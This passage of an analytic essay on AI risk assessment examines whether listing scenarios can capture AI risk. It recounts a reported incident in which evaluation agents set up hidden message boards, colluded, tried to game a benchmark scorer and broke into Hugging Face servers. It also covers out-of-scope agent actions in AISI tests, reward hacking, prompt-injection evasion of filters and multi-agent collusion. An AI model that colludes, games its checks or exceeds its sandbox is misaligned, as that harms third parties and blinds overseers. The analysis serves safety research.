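| Better exam scores | More competent advice, including on harmful subjects | Higher probabilities |
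| More programs that work | Malware is more likely to work | Higher probability |
| More toxic text in larger models | A known harm becomes more frequent | Higher probability |
| General access through a game | Users get around controls on direct customers | New class |
| Narrow fine-tuning, broad misbehavior | Harm appears outside the subject of the training | New class |

A sudden jump in ability can make a scenario's estimated probability badly wrong even when the scenario is already on the list, as in the malware example from Zanotti and colleagues. An ability leaves a gap in the list only if nobody imagined it or everybody dismissed it.

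An experiment by Ganguli and colleagues is harder to classify. They gave language models short descriptions of defendants from Florida and asked whether each would commit another crime within two years. Nobody had built the models for this. The largest was right 63 percent of the time, against 66 percent for COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The largest model was also racially biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones when the description mentioned race, and 1.5 times as often when it did not. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

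Biased risk scores were already a familiar problem with COMPAS, but the mechanism was new. An official could now get a score from a general-purpose model without anyone having built or approved a tool for the job. Biased scoring therefore counts as a new class of scenario for a language model, though assessors could have found it by reviewing the decisions that other software already makes.

The test also depends on how broadly the assessors define their classes. A list with a single row called "misuse" would never need another row for misuse, but nobody could give that row a sensible probability or choose a safeguard for it. Narrower classes have probabilities that are easier to estimate, but they are more likely to leave something out. A claim that new abilities add no new classes means little unless the existing classes are narrow enough to estimate.

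The table can't show how often new classes appear, because researchers chose these examples to illustrate surprise. It probably also undercounts them, because benchmarks contain only tasks that somebody thought of and so miss abilities that nobody imagined. Additions to developers' lists of dangerous capabilities would be better evidence, since those lists are about harm.

A change in probability can still make an estimate badly wrong. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and a new model raises the chance of success at each step from 80 to 95 percent. By the same formula as before, the chance of completing the attack rises from about 1 to 36 percent. An improvement in general skill would also change the probabilities in many rows at once, so the total could be far too low even if no scenario is missing.

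Assessors can account for many of the scenarios that new capabilities add by testing each new model and revising their probabilities before its release. New uses are harder to plan for because they can appear between releases. AI Dungeon's players found new uses for GPT-3 without a new version of the model, which would not have prompted a reassessment by a developer that reassesses risk only at release.

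## Do tools and interacting agents multiply the scenarios?

Users can give a model a new purpose by typing something different. Companies can also change what it can do by connecting it to tools and other agents. Jackson and colleagues therefore want risk models to cover the whole system, including its tools and interfaces, rather than the model alone. They also think current methods can't handle the number of variables and interactions involved.

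### Counting sequences and groups

Suppose an agent has ten tools, such as a browser, a calendar and a code interpreter, and picks one at each step. One step allows 10 possibilities, two steps allow 100, and every further step multiplies the number by ten. A job of 30 steps therefore allows

10 × 10 × … × 10 = 10³⁰ action sequences.

That is far too many to test, and 30 steps is a short job. After AI agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

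With several agents, assessors also have to consider which agents affect which. A group of *n* agents contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,200 agents, roughly the number that joined forces before that break-in, make

1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400 pairs

and about 287 million groups of three. Timing adds more possibilities. Two agents that take 30 steps each can interleave their steps in about 10¹⁷ ways, and the order matters if one agent deletes a file that the other is about to read.

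Even these large figures count only the choice of tool and leave out what the tool acts on. An instruction to delete the oldest folder is harmless on a scratch disk but disastrous on a disk of backups. An agent may also act on notes it saved last week, which a test that starts with a blank memory won't show. Other companies' websites and software packages change without notice, so a sequence of actions that was safe in testing can have a new effect even though the agent and its instructions are the same.

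As with prompts, a huge number of sequences is weak evidence that whole classes of scenario are missing. Interaction gives a better reason to suspect it, because harm can come from parts that all pass their tests. Suppose the firm with the e-mail agent adds a scheduling agent, which sends the firm's shared calendar to business partners every morning. The e-mail agent starts copying customers' records into calendar entries for staff to use in meetings, so the records now leave the firm every day. Someone who tested either agent alone would probably find nothing wrong, since each is doing its job. No attacker is involved, and the reviewer of outgoing files has nothing to check because the records leave in calendar entries.

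### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but fail to reach it, like two careful drivers who keep to different sides of the road. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, such as between competing sellers or between a model and the model meant to check its work.

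Hammond and colleagues complain that developers build and test today's systems in isolation, and one of their experiments shows that such tests can miss failures that arise when systems interact. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. A vision model described traffic scenes to both. Unspecialized copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialized pair failed in 31 of 40. Either specialized model would presumably have done well if tested alone against its own country's rule.

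The researchers built the clash into this experiment, and GPT-3.5 was already an old model, so the result is weak evidence of how often such failures will happen. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as models get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals are at odds with the result people want, so greater ability might make these problems worse.

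For conflict, they cite GovSim, a benchmark in which groups of language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on industrial pollution. Its developers tested 15 models, and even with the best one, the agents kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases. Evidence for collusion comes from real markets. German gasoline stations began widely adopting price-setting algorithms in 2017, and where two stations competed, adoption raised their margins by 28 percent. Those algorithms were far simpler than language models, and such software can learn to collude without anyone intending it.

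Developers can catch some of this by testing agents together, for example by running a thousand copies of their own model in one simulation. But the model will interact with agents that their customers' suppliers will be running next year, which developers can't include in the simulation.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case began as a test that OpenAI was running in July 2026. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

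Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI models, and one of the three came from Redwood Research, another safety group. The researchers found that about 1,200 of the agents had turned a software service they all used into a message board. The board began on the evening of July 8, when an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents were posting on it. By July 13, the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

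They soon divided up the work. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. Some agents ruined their own chances of finishing their task to run an experiment for the others. On July 11 the group attacked Hugging Face, with about 700 agents taking part. They gained control of servers there and obtained some private data.

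The apparent motive was a better score on the test. Within hours of the first message, agents had found a way to produce the correct flag without breaking into anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that none of this improved their scores.

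OpenAI traces the behavior to several causes. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and earlier training had rewarded some complicated forms of cheating. They also adopted one another's goals. One agent paused after noting that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. But some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

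The counts of agents and messages come from logs and seem reliable. The account of motives deserves more caution. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material in about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. About 5 percent of the agents involved were running on that same model, and the rest were copies of an unreleased research model. METR warns that its AI readers made mistakes, that it probably missed some of those mistakes, and that it can't rule out deliberate deception.

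### Why sharing changes the probabilities

METR believes that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose an attack needs five separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making any one of them. (The figures are invented, and the chances are independent.) A lone agent makes all five with probability (1/1,000)⁵. With 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is about

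1,200 × 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ 1 in a trillion.

If the agents share what they find, each discovery has to be made only once by anybody. The chance that somebody makes a given one is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70 percent, and the chance that the group makes all five is

0.70⁵ ≈ 17 percent.

An assessor who tested one agent and multiplied by 1,200 would be wrong by a factor of more than 100 billion, even though the attack has the same five steps with one agent or many. This error belongs under model uncertainty, because the assessor can list the scenario and still wrongly model the agents as independent.

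Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for attacks in which later stages depend on earlier ones, but warn that the networks scale badly. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which events depend on which, with a probability for each event under every combination of its causes. An event that depends on 20 yes-or-no causes needs 2²⁰ probabilities, over a million, unless the assessor makes simplifying assumptions. Experts find it hard to give even a handful of well-calibrated probabilities.

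### Was it on anyone's list?

The incident looks like a good example for critics of enumeration. Yet researchers had listed most of its ingredients well before July 2026.

| What the agents did | Class already on a list |
|---|---|
| Tried to trick the scorer instead of solving the task | Reward hacking, in a 2016 survey cited by Hammond and colleagues |
| Cooperated when they should have worked alone | Collusion, in Hammond and colleagues |
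| Achieved together what a single agent probably couldn't | Emergent capabilities, in Hammond and colleagues |
| Attacked one target in their hundreds | Swarm attacks, in Hammond and colleagues |
| Followed other agents' instructions against their own first judgment | Close to multi-agent jailbreaks, in Wisakanto and colleagues |

The two lists include these items separately, but neither describes a chain that leads from an unsolvable test question, through a shared message board, to an attack on another company. Two lists are too few to show that nobody had modeled such a chain, and a laboratory might have done so privately. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of emergent behavior among advanced agents "necessarily quite speculative", so it offers little basis for a numerical estimate.

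A list of individual failures doesn't cover their combinations. Hammond and colleagues' overview table has 33 kinds of failure, which can form 237,336 different sets of five. Most of these sets would make no sense as a scenario or would add nothing new, but someone has to find the rest. A risk model with separate rows for "swarm attacks" and "reward hacking" doesn't show how one could lead to the other or how likely that is.

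Still, OpenAI had its own evidence as well as the published lists. Its agents left their first message for one another on May 12, during training, and an internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access late that month. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know what the team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on others. A team that had read the May transcripts could have asked what would happen if agents stuck on a hacking test shared a channel, and then drawn a good part of the event tree. This fits Garrick's explanation that assessments are incomplete because people stop short of what they know how to do, so it does not give the critics an example of a scenario that a diligent team would have missed.

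One of the three investigators nevertheless wrote a personal essay in Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. This surprise is hard to interpret, because people can be surprised by an event they never thought of or by one they expected to happen years later.

### How often do agents overstep?

A second incident in the same month, in a much smaller test, gives a rough rate for agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Willison (2026), quoting the technical paper, gives the dates as July 25 to 28 and the number of challenges as two.

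Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope in 122 runs with seven models. The actions came from 10 of the runs, or 8 percent. If the runs were a fair and independent sample, the true share of runs with such actions could plausibly be from about 5 to 14 percent. Runs of one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, so the combined figure doesn't show the large differences between models. The attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. In the most serious case, the person the agent targeted rejected the code it offered.

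The 8 percent figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists five factors that may have contributed, including that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. With clearer instructions and working filters, the share might be far lower. The figure is also a share of runs, not a measure of harm, so it can't substitute for a row in a risk estimate.

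Agents in contact with one another behaved very differently at OpenAI. When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and METR found that over 90 percent of them joined in. The two figures aren't directly comparable, partly because most of the agents that found the board had already started looking for a way to cheat. Even so, a rate measured on separate runs would have been a poor guide to what these agents did once they could read each other's messages.

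### Cutting the number down

Defenders of enumeration can fairly answer that almost none of the 10³⁰ sequences matter. They include reading the same page 30 times, and many reorderings of steps that lead to the same result. An assessor also doesn't need to examine each of the 719,400 pairs of agents, because agents on a message board need only access to the board, not a separate link for each pair. The assessor can instead check whether the agents can reach anything they can all write to.

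That question might have exposed the problem at OpenAI, but it covers more than a single board. METR found that the agents had set up another board about five hours before the main one, and that some passed files through outside services. OpenAI erased an earlier board when it rebuilt the shared service in early July, but agents had a new one running within days. All of these cases belong to the class "agents communicate," so a safeguard that removes one board addresses only part of it.

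Grouping sequences also requires the assessor to know which ones are harmless, which can depend on what other agents do. Leaving a note that asks for help and copying a customer's record into a calendar both look harmless in a transcript, but the copying exposes the customer's record if a second agent sends the calendar out. Assessors who discard sequences by looking at one agent at a time will discard some that are dangerous in combination, and an attacker who understood this could choose those sequences deliberately.

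Developers can also reduce the number of possible sequences by giving agents fewer tools and permissions. Removing five of the ten tools leaves 5³⁰ sequences, or about 10²¹, which is a billion times fewer but still far too many to test. Which capabilities developers remove matters more than how many sequences they eliminate. An agent that can't send anything outside the firm can't leak records through any of the remaining sequences, as long as the restriction holds.

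OpenAI offers some evidence that such restrictions work. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. When the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made these measurements itself, after learning what to look for.

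A hundredfold reduction may also help less than it sounds when agents are numerous and can share. If 1 agent in 100 would otherwise misbehave, the safeguard brings this down to 1 in 10,000, which still leaves about three among 30,000 agents, and a single agent was enough to start the message board. But the safeguard should also make other agents less likely to follow, so the total reduction could be larger than the reduction for a single agent. Only tests with many agents at once could settle this.

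OpenAI's agents were already under restrictions, too. For these tests, the company had turned off internet access and communication between agents, but had left them a way to install software because the tasks required it. That permission turned out to allow much more than its designers had in mind. Pruning a scenario tree by permissions can therefore remove only scenarios that someone has listed, not those that nobody knew a permission made possible.

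### Starting from unsafe states

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) avoids listing sequences altogether. Safety engineers developed it for systems that can fail even though every part works as designed, and Mylius applied it to frontier AI in 2025. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, and then the unsafe states of the system that could lead to those losses. Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each part, and what information comes back. For every control action they then consider four possibilities:

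1. The controller fails to take the action when safety requires it.
2. The controller takes the action when it is unsafe to do so.
3. The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The action stops too soon or goes on too long.

Finally, they look for possible causes of each of these. A system with 25 control actions gives 100 cases to examine, no matter how many sequences its agents could produce.

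For OpenAI's test, one unsafe state would be "an agent under evaluation can change a system outside the evaluation." This description covers the attack on Hugging Face, the attempts that AISI discovered, and any number of routes that no agent has tried. Stopping a run is one of the control actions. An analyst who asked why staff might fail to stop a dangerous run would look at how warnings reach the people in charge, which is where OpenAI's response broke down between May and July. An event tree built from agents' actions could easily omit how those warnings are passed on.

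But STPA depends on the diagram. A diagram of OpenAI's test as planned would have shown each agent in its own box, with no lines between them. A careful analyst might have asked what could break that separation and found the shared service, but the method doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask. Analysts must also name the losses at the start, as they must when tracing backward from a harm to the capabilities it requires.

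The method also doesn't produce probabilities, the *p* in Kaplan and Garrick's triplet. A developer can use it to identify which safeguards the system needs, but a regulator who wants to compare a model's total risk with some limit would still need another method. And a diagram of control suits a test that one company runs better than it suits the open internet, where thousands of firms operate agents that meet one another, no one controls them all, and the connections change from day to day.

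## Do attackers move risk into scenarios nobody modeled?

Many accidents happen at the same rate whether or not anybody has prepared for them, but attackers can adapt to defenses. A burglar who finds one house locked may well try the house next door. One argument against enumeration is therefore that attackers could concentrate risk in the scenarios missing from a list.

### A hundred routes

Imagine 100 ways to cause some harm, all equally damaging. Defenders list 90 of them, block those 90 completely, and never think of the other ten. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

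Suppose there are 100 routes to harm and safeguards block 90 of them. If a fault strikes 100 times a year and hits a route at random, about 90 of the faults run into a safeguard and 10 cause harm, so the harm falls by 90 percent. If the hazard is instead 100 attackers a year who can see which routes are open and switch to them without extra effort, each takes one of the ten open routes, and the harm doesn't fall at all.

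Once the safeguards are in place, the remaining risk in the defenders' model is zero in both cases. The actual totals are 10 incidents a year from the random fault and 100 from the attackers. Before the safeguards, with attackers spread evenly over the routes, the model would have counted 90 of their 100 attacks. When the safeguards blocked the listed routes, the attackers moved those 90 attacks to unlisted ones.

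Free choice is an extreme assumption. Attackers usually have to look for an open route, and looking costs money. Let them try routes one at a time in random order. With all 100 routes open, the first try works. With ten open, an attacker needs on average

(100 + 1) / (10 + 1) ≈ 9.2 tries.

Suppose attackers' expected gains are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and each attacker goes ahead only if their expected gain exceeds the expected cost of the search.

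| Cost of each try (dollars) | Attackers who go ahead with 100 routes open | Attackers who go ahead with 10 routes open | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 91% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 95% | 54% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 8% | 91% |

When each attempt costs an attacker 10,000 dollars, the safeguards work about as well against attackers as against harm that arises by chance. Safeguards also work better when attackers stick to methods they already know. If 60 percent of attackers know only one method each, spread evenly over the 100 routes, and the other 40 percent can search the routes at no cost, the safeguards reduce harm by 54 percent.

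### The quarrel over terrorism risk

Terrorism analysts have argued over this problem since the years after September 11, 2001, when American officials had to decide which targets to protect. Several of their methods used the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that such methods can be a poor guide to spending. One problem is that the formula leaves out correlations between the terms, which can reverse a ranking.

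For example, thieves try each of two warehouses on half of all nights. The first has a guard on half of the nights, and a break-in works only when the guard is away. The second has no guard, but its lock stops four in ten attempts. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 break-ins a night at the first warehouse and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 at the second, so the second looks riskier. But if the thieves watch the first warehouse and come only when the guard is away, they succeed every time, and the true rate is 0.5 break-ins a night.

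The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used a more elaborate method, borrowed from reactor safety studies, in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* explains that the assessment was an event tree with 17 stages and up to about a billion paths. Twelve of the stages were decisions by the terrorists, such as which of eight kinds of target to attack and which of 28 biological agents to use. Experts supplied probabilities for the options. The tree had no path for an attack that used two agents at once.

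That description is a chapter of the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a review that DHS had requested. The review found mathematical mistakes and unnecessary complexity, and it questioned how the assessment represented terrorists. Five members of the review committee, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), explained this last objection in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* by asking how the method would have handled September 11. Experts would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its choosing planes as the weapon. Multiplying the two would have made the risk look insignificant. But the terrorists chose the target and the weapon to suit their aims, not at random.

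Any single plot described in detail should get a small probability, but this is less of a problem for event trees than it sounds, because a tree adds up the probabilities of all the plots. Attackers' ability to choose is a more serious problem. If they pick whichever plot looks best to them, the probability of each plot depends on what defenders have done about the others, so nobody can set these probabilities before choosing the defense.

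Ezell and colleagues defended the method in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that every probability depends on what the assessor knows at the time, whether it concerns terrorism, an earthquake, or a broken pump. This view is reasonable, because someone who doesn't know what an opponent will do can still state odds on it, as poker players often do. Ezell later added that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when making their estimates.

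### What the attacker knows

Brown and Cox (2011) addressed this question with a series of invented cases in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. In one, experts rank five attacks from most to least likely. The attacker reads the ranking and avoids the top two because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. He carries out the third. If he had instead tried whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed, any ranking would have come true.

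Keeping the ranking secret doesn't solve the problem. In another case an attacker can carry out plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender has enough money to cut the deaths to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. An attacker who knows only these odds will choose B, so the defender should spend everything on B.

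Now let the attacker find out beforehand whether B will work. If it will, he uses it, and if it won't, he tries A. The expected number of lives saved is then

- everything spent on B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000
- money split between A and B: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The best defense has changed, although each plan is as likely to work as before. The attacker will learn something that only he will know, and this raises the probability that he will try A from zero to 40 percent.

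Records of past attacks can mislead in the same way. Brown and Cox imagine an organization whose elite and ordinary members the defender can't tell apart.

| Who attacked | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite members | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary members | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

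The defender sees only the bottom row and strengthens defenses against type A. But type B works about twice as often for both groups. It looks harmless in the totals because the elite members have rarely used it. If the new defenses push attackers from A to B, each group succeeds about twice as often as before.

Ezell objected that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work at full scale. In their reply, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox said that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and that analysts can't take account of what terrorists know if they don't know it themselves. They are right about the logic. But the examples can't show how often real attackers have decisive information that defenders lack, and splitting the money saves only 7 percent more lives than spending it all on B. (Brown had also sat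 on the review committee and written the September 11 article with Parnell, so the critics were a smaller group than their publications suggest.)

### Models in which the attacker chooses

Parnell and colleagues recommended three techniques that work out the attackers' best action instead of asking experts how likely it is. In a decision tree of this kind, some branches still depend on chance, such as whether a batch of bacteria survives. At the attacker's branches, the analyst works out which option would be best for the attacker, given what the attacker would know by then. A game-theoretic model treats the defender's choices the same way.

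In *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, an appendix to the review, Brown, Carlyle and Wood built a model in which the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and attacks, and the defender then limits the damage with what the investment paid for. Two of the defenses in their numerical example show how this differs from a fixed-probability estimate. The damage figures are theirs, in arbitrary units, but the fixed probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 percent for the three attacks are added here for illustration.

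| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average with fixed probabilities | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First defense | 10 | 5 | 7 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Second defense | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.4 | 8 |

An analyst who trusts the fixed probabilities picks the first defense. The attacker sees this defense, chooses attack 1 and does 10 units of damage. The second defense limits the damage to 8 units, and measures taken after the attack, such as handing out vaccine, reduce it to 6.5. Similarly, when an analyst can't tell what the attacker knows, Brown and Cox recommend listing every set of attack probabilities that fits the evidence and choosing the defense whose worst result is least bad.

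These models still need a list of attacks. Modeling the attacker's choice improves the probability estimates for listed attacks, but it does not find missing ones. A fourth attack that does 12 units of damage under either defense would make both worst-case figures wrong, and the calculation would not reveal the error. In the example with 100 routes, an analyst with a perfect game-theoretic model of the 90 listed routes would conclude that the attackers had no options left once the defenders had blocked those 90.

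Brown and Cox also recommend that governments spend less effort guessing where attackers will strike and more on resilience, so that power grids and water supplies keep working or recover quickly after a wide range of disruptions. This recommendation is more useful against scenarios nobody listed, because a measure that reduces the damage from any successful attack also works when nobody predicted the attack.

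### Attacks on AI systems

The event tree for the e-mail agent has the same weakness as the DHS assessment. The agent's filter misses one hidden instruction in ten, but an attacker who can buy the same filter can test e-mails privately and send only those that pass. The filter then stops none of them, and the expected loss rises tenfold, from $101,500 to $1,015,000 a year. The tree already includes every path that leads to this loss, so its only error is the probability that the filter misses an instruction.

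If the attacker also learns about the reviewer of outgoing files, he can avoid the reviewer by having the agent leak the records through its web searches. If the agent obeys him as often as before, two of the year's ten attacks succeed and cost the firm 4 million dollars, none of which appears in the tree.

Risk models built for AI still tend to represent attackers by estimated numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine representative kinds of cyberattack. Each model combines the number of attackers, yearly attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. Cybersecurity experts, and language models playing experts, estimated how these factors would change as AI systems scored higher on hacking benchmarks. In seven of the nine models, the AI of the time increased the total risk.

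The benchmark scores let such a model keep up with improvements in AI, but changes in defenses are harder to handle. If companies used the results to shut down the riskiest of the nine kinds of attack, someone would have to estimate again how many attackers had moved to the other eight, or to a kind outside the nine. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

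Recent research generally finds that language model defenses do much worse against attackers who study and adapt to them than against known attacks.

### The AI system as its own searcher

Wisakanto and colleagues argue that an AI system can itself discover and exploit ways of failing that its designers did not model, for example by satisfying its objective in a way nobody expected. They contrast AI systems with power grids, whose failure rates engineers can calculate from those of their generators, lines and breakers. A neural network doesn't divide into parts in this way. Wisakanto and colleagues write that, for a traditional risk assessor, modeling one is like modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation.

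An AI system can move risk into unmodeled scenarios without being hostile. Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If a task has 100 shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the work, and developers penalize 90 of them, training will reinforce any of the other 10 that the model tries. An agent can also try one approach after another within a single job, as OpenAI's agents did before the attack on Hugging Face.

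In many AI failures, however, the system isn't searching for another route to a goal. An agent that deletes customers' records because it misread a request has failed much as a pump does, and a safeguard against deletion won't make it look for another way to cause the same harm. Wisakanto and colleagues' argument applies to systems under pressure to reach a goal, and it includes no estimate of how often they find new ways to fail. Unlike terrorism analysts, developers can also run the same system thousands of times and watch which routes it takes, though this helps only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in use.

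### When searching pays

Real attackers often don't search for scenarios nobody has modeled. A criminal with a working method can keep using it on victims who have no defense against it, and attackers exploit only a small share of publicly known software flaws. As long as listed routes stay open at enough targets, the easiest attack is usually one that somebody has already listed.

Defenders can search too. The National Academies review discusses red-teaming, in which a team plays the terrorists and tries to win. AI developers also use red teams, and language models can now do part of the work, as in Ugarte and colleagues' tests. If defenders in the 100-route example have an even chance of finding each of the ten missing routes before attackers do, they will find all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. If AI raises that chance to 90 percent, they will find all ten in 35 percent of attempts.

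Defenders may not need to find every route. With one route left open, an attacker needs about 50 tries on average. At 5,000 dollars a try, the search costs about 250,000 dollars, which is more than any attacker in the example could gain. But AI can also make searching cheaper for attackers. At 1,000 dollars a try, the search costs about 50,000 dollars, and half of the attackers would go ahead. The outcome depends on whether AI helps defenders close routes faster than it lowers the cost of looking for them. Attackers have the easier job when they can practice in private, for instance on a model whose weights anyone can download, because their failed attempts don't alert anyone.

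Risk concentrates in unmodeled scenarios only if defenders have blocked most of the routes they listed, since attackers would otherwise keep using those. There must also be other routes to comparable harm that no general safeguard covers. The attackers must care more about the result than the method, and they must be able to find a new route before defenders do, with less effort than the route is worth to them. A fraudster who sends the same email to a million people rarely meets these last two conditions. Government hackers with a year to spend on one target probably do, and so might an AI agent in training, which can make thousands of attempts with very little effort. When attackers can search this way, a risk estimate may be roughly right when assessors make it and far too low once defenders have acted on it.

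## How much of the total risk can lie outside the model?

Even if the critics are right that nobody can list every AI scenario, they still have to show that the missing scenarios could carry more risk than all those in the estimate. Much of that argument is arithmetic, and a well-known version of it comes from a debate about particle colliders.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Before the Large Hadron Collider began operating, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists published arguments that it would not. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked how worried someone should still be after reading safety arguments like these.

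Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the report's argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability that two things both hold is the probability of the second times the probability of the first given the second. This turns the equation into

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning holds. Suppose it puts this at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the argument, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if there is one. Then

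P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the report had said one in a trillion, the reader's answer would still be about one in a million.

Some evidence supports the first 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. No such evidence supports the second 1 in 1,000, the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. A reader who puts that chance at one in a million gets a total of only about two in a billion. So the formula shows that the true risk could be far above the reported one, but how far depends on a number the reader has to guess.

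### Other ways to be wrong

An argument can be flawed in ways other than missing a scenario. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, and give historical examples of failures in each. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced data in imperial units and another processed it as metric.

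Their example of a failed model comes closest to a missing scenario. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They were leading physicists who understood the nuclear theory and knew how much was at stake, but their model left out what one of the ingredients, lithium-7, would do, and it supplied most of the energy. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where one man died.

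Other disasters happened even though the scenario was on somebody's list. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recounts how engineers at the company that supplied the space shuttle's booster rockets warned about their rubber seals six months before the *Challenger* exploded in 1986, and how managers overruled them the night before the launch. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing the shuttle on each flight. Engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. Someone who was 99 percent sure of the managers' figure, and gave the engineers' figure the other 1 percent, should have put the risk at

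0.99 × 1/100,000 + 0.01 × 1/100 ≈ 1 in 9,000

which is 11 times what the managers aimed for, without a single missing scenario. A very low risk estimate for an AI system can fail in this way too, so a complete list would remove only some of the reasons to doubt it.

### Modeled plus unmodeled

For omissions alone, the sum is simpler:

total risk = modeled risk + unmodeled risk

Strictly, this holds for probabilities only if the two kinds of scenario can't both happen, but the error is tiny when both are rare. Suppose the missing scenarios together have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

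| Modeled risk | Total risk | Share from missing scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 5.1% | 2% |
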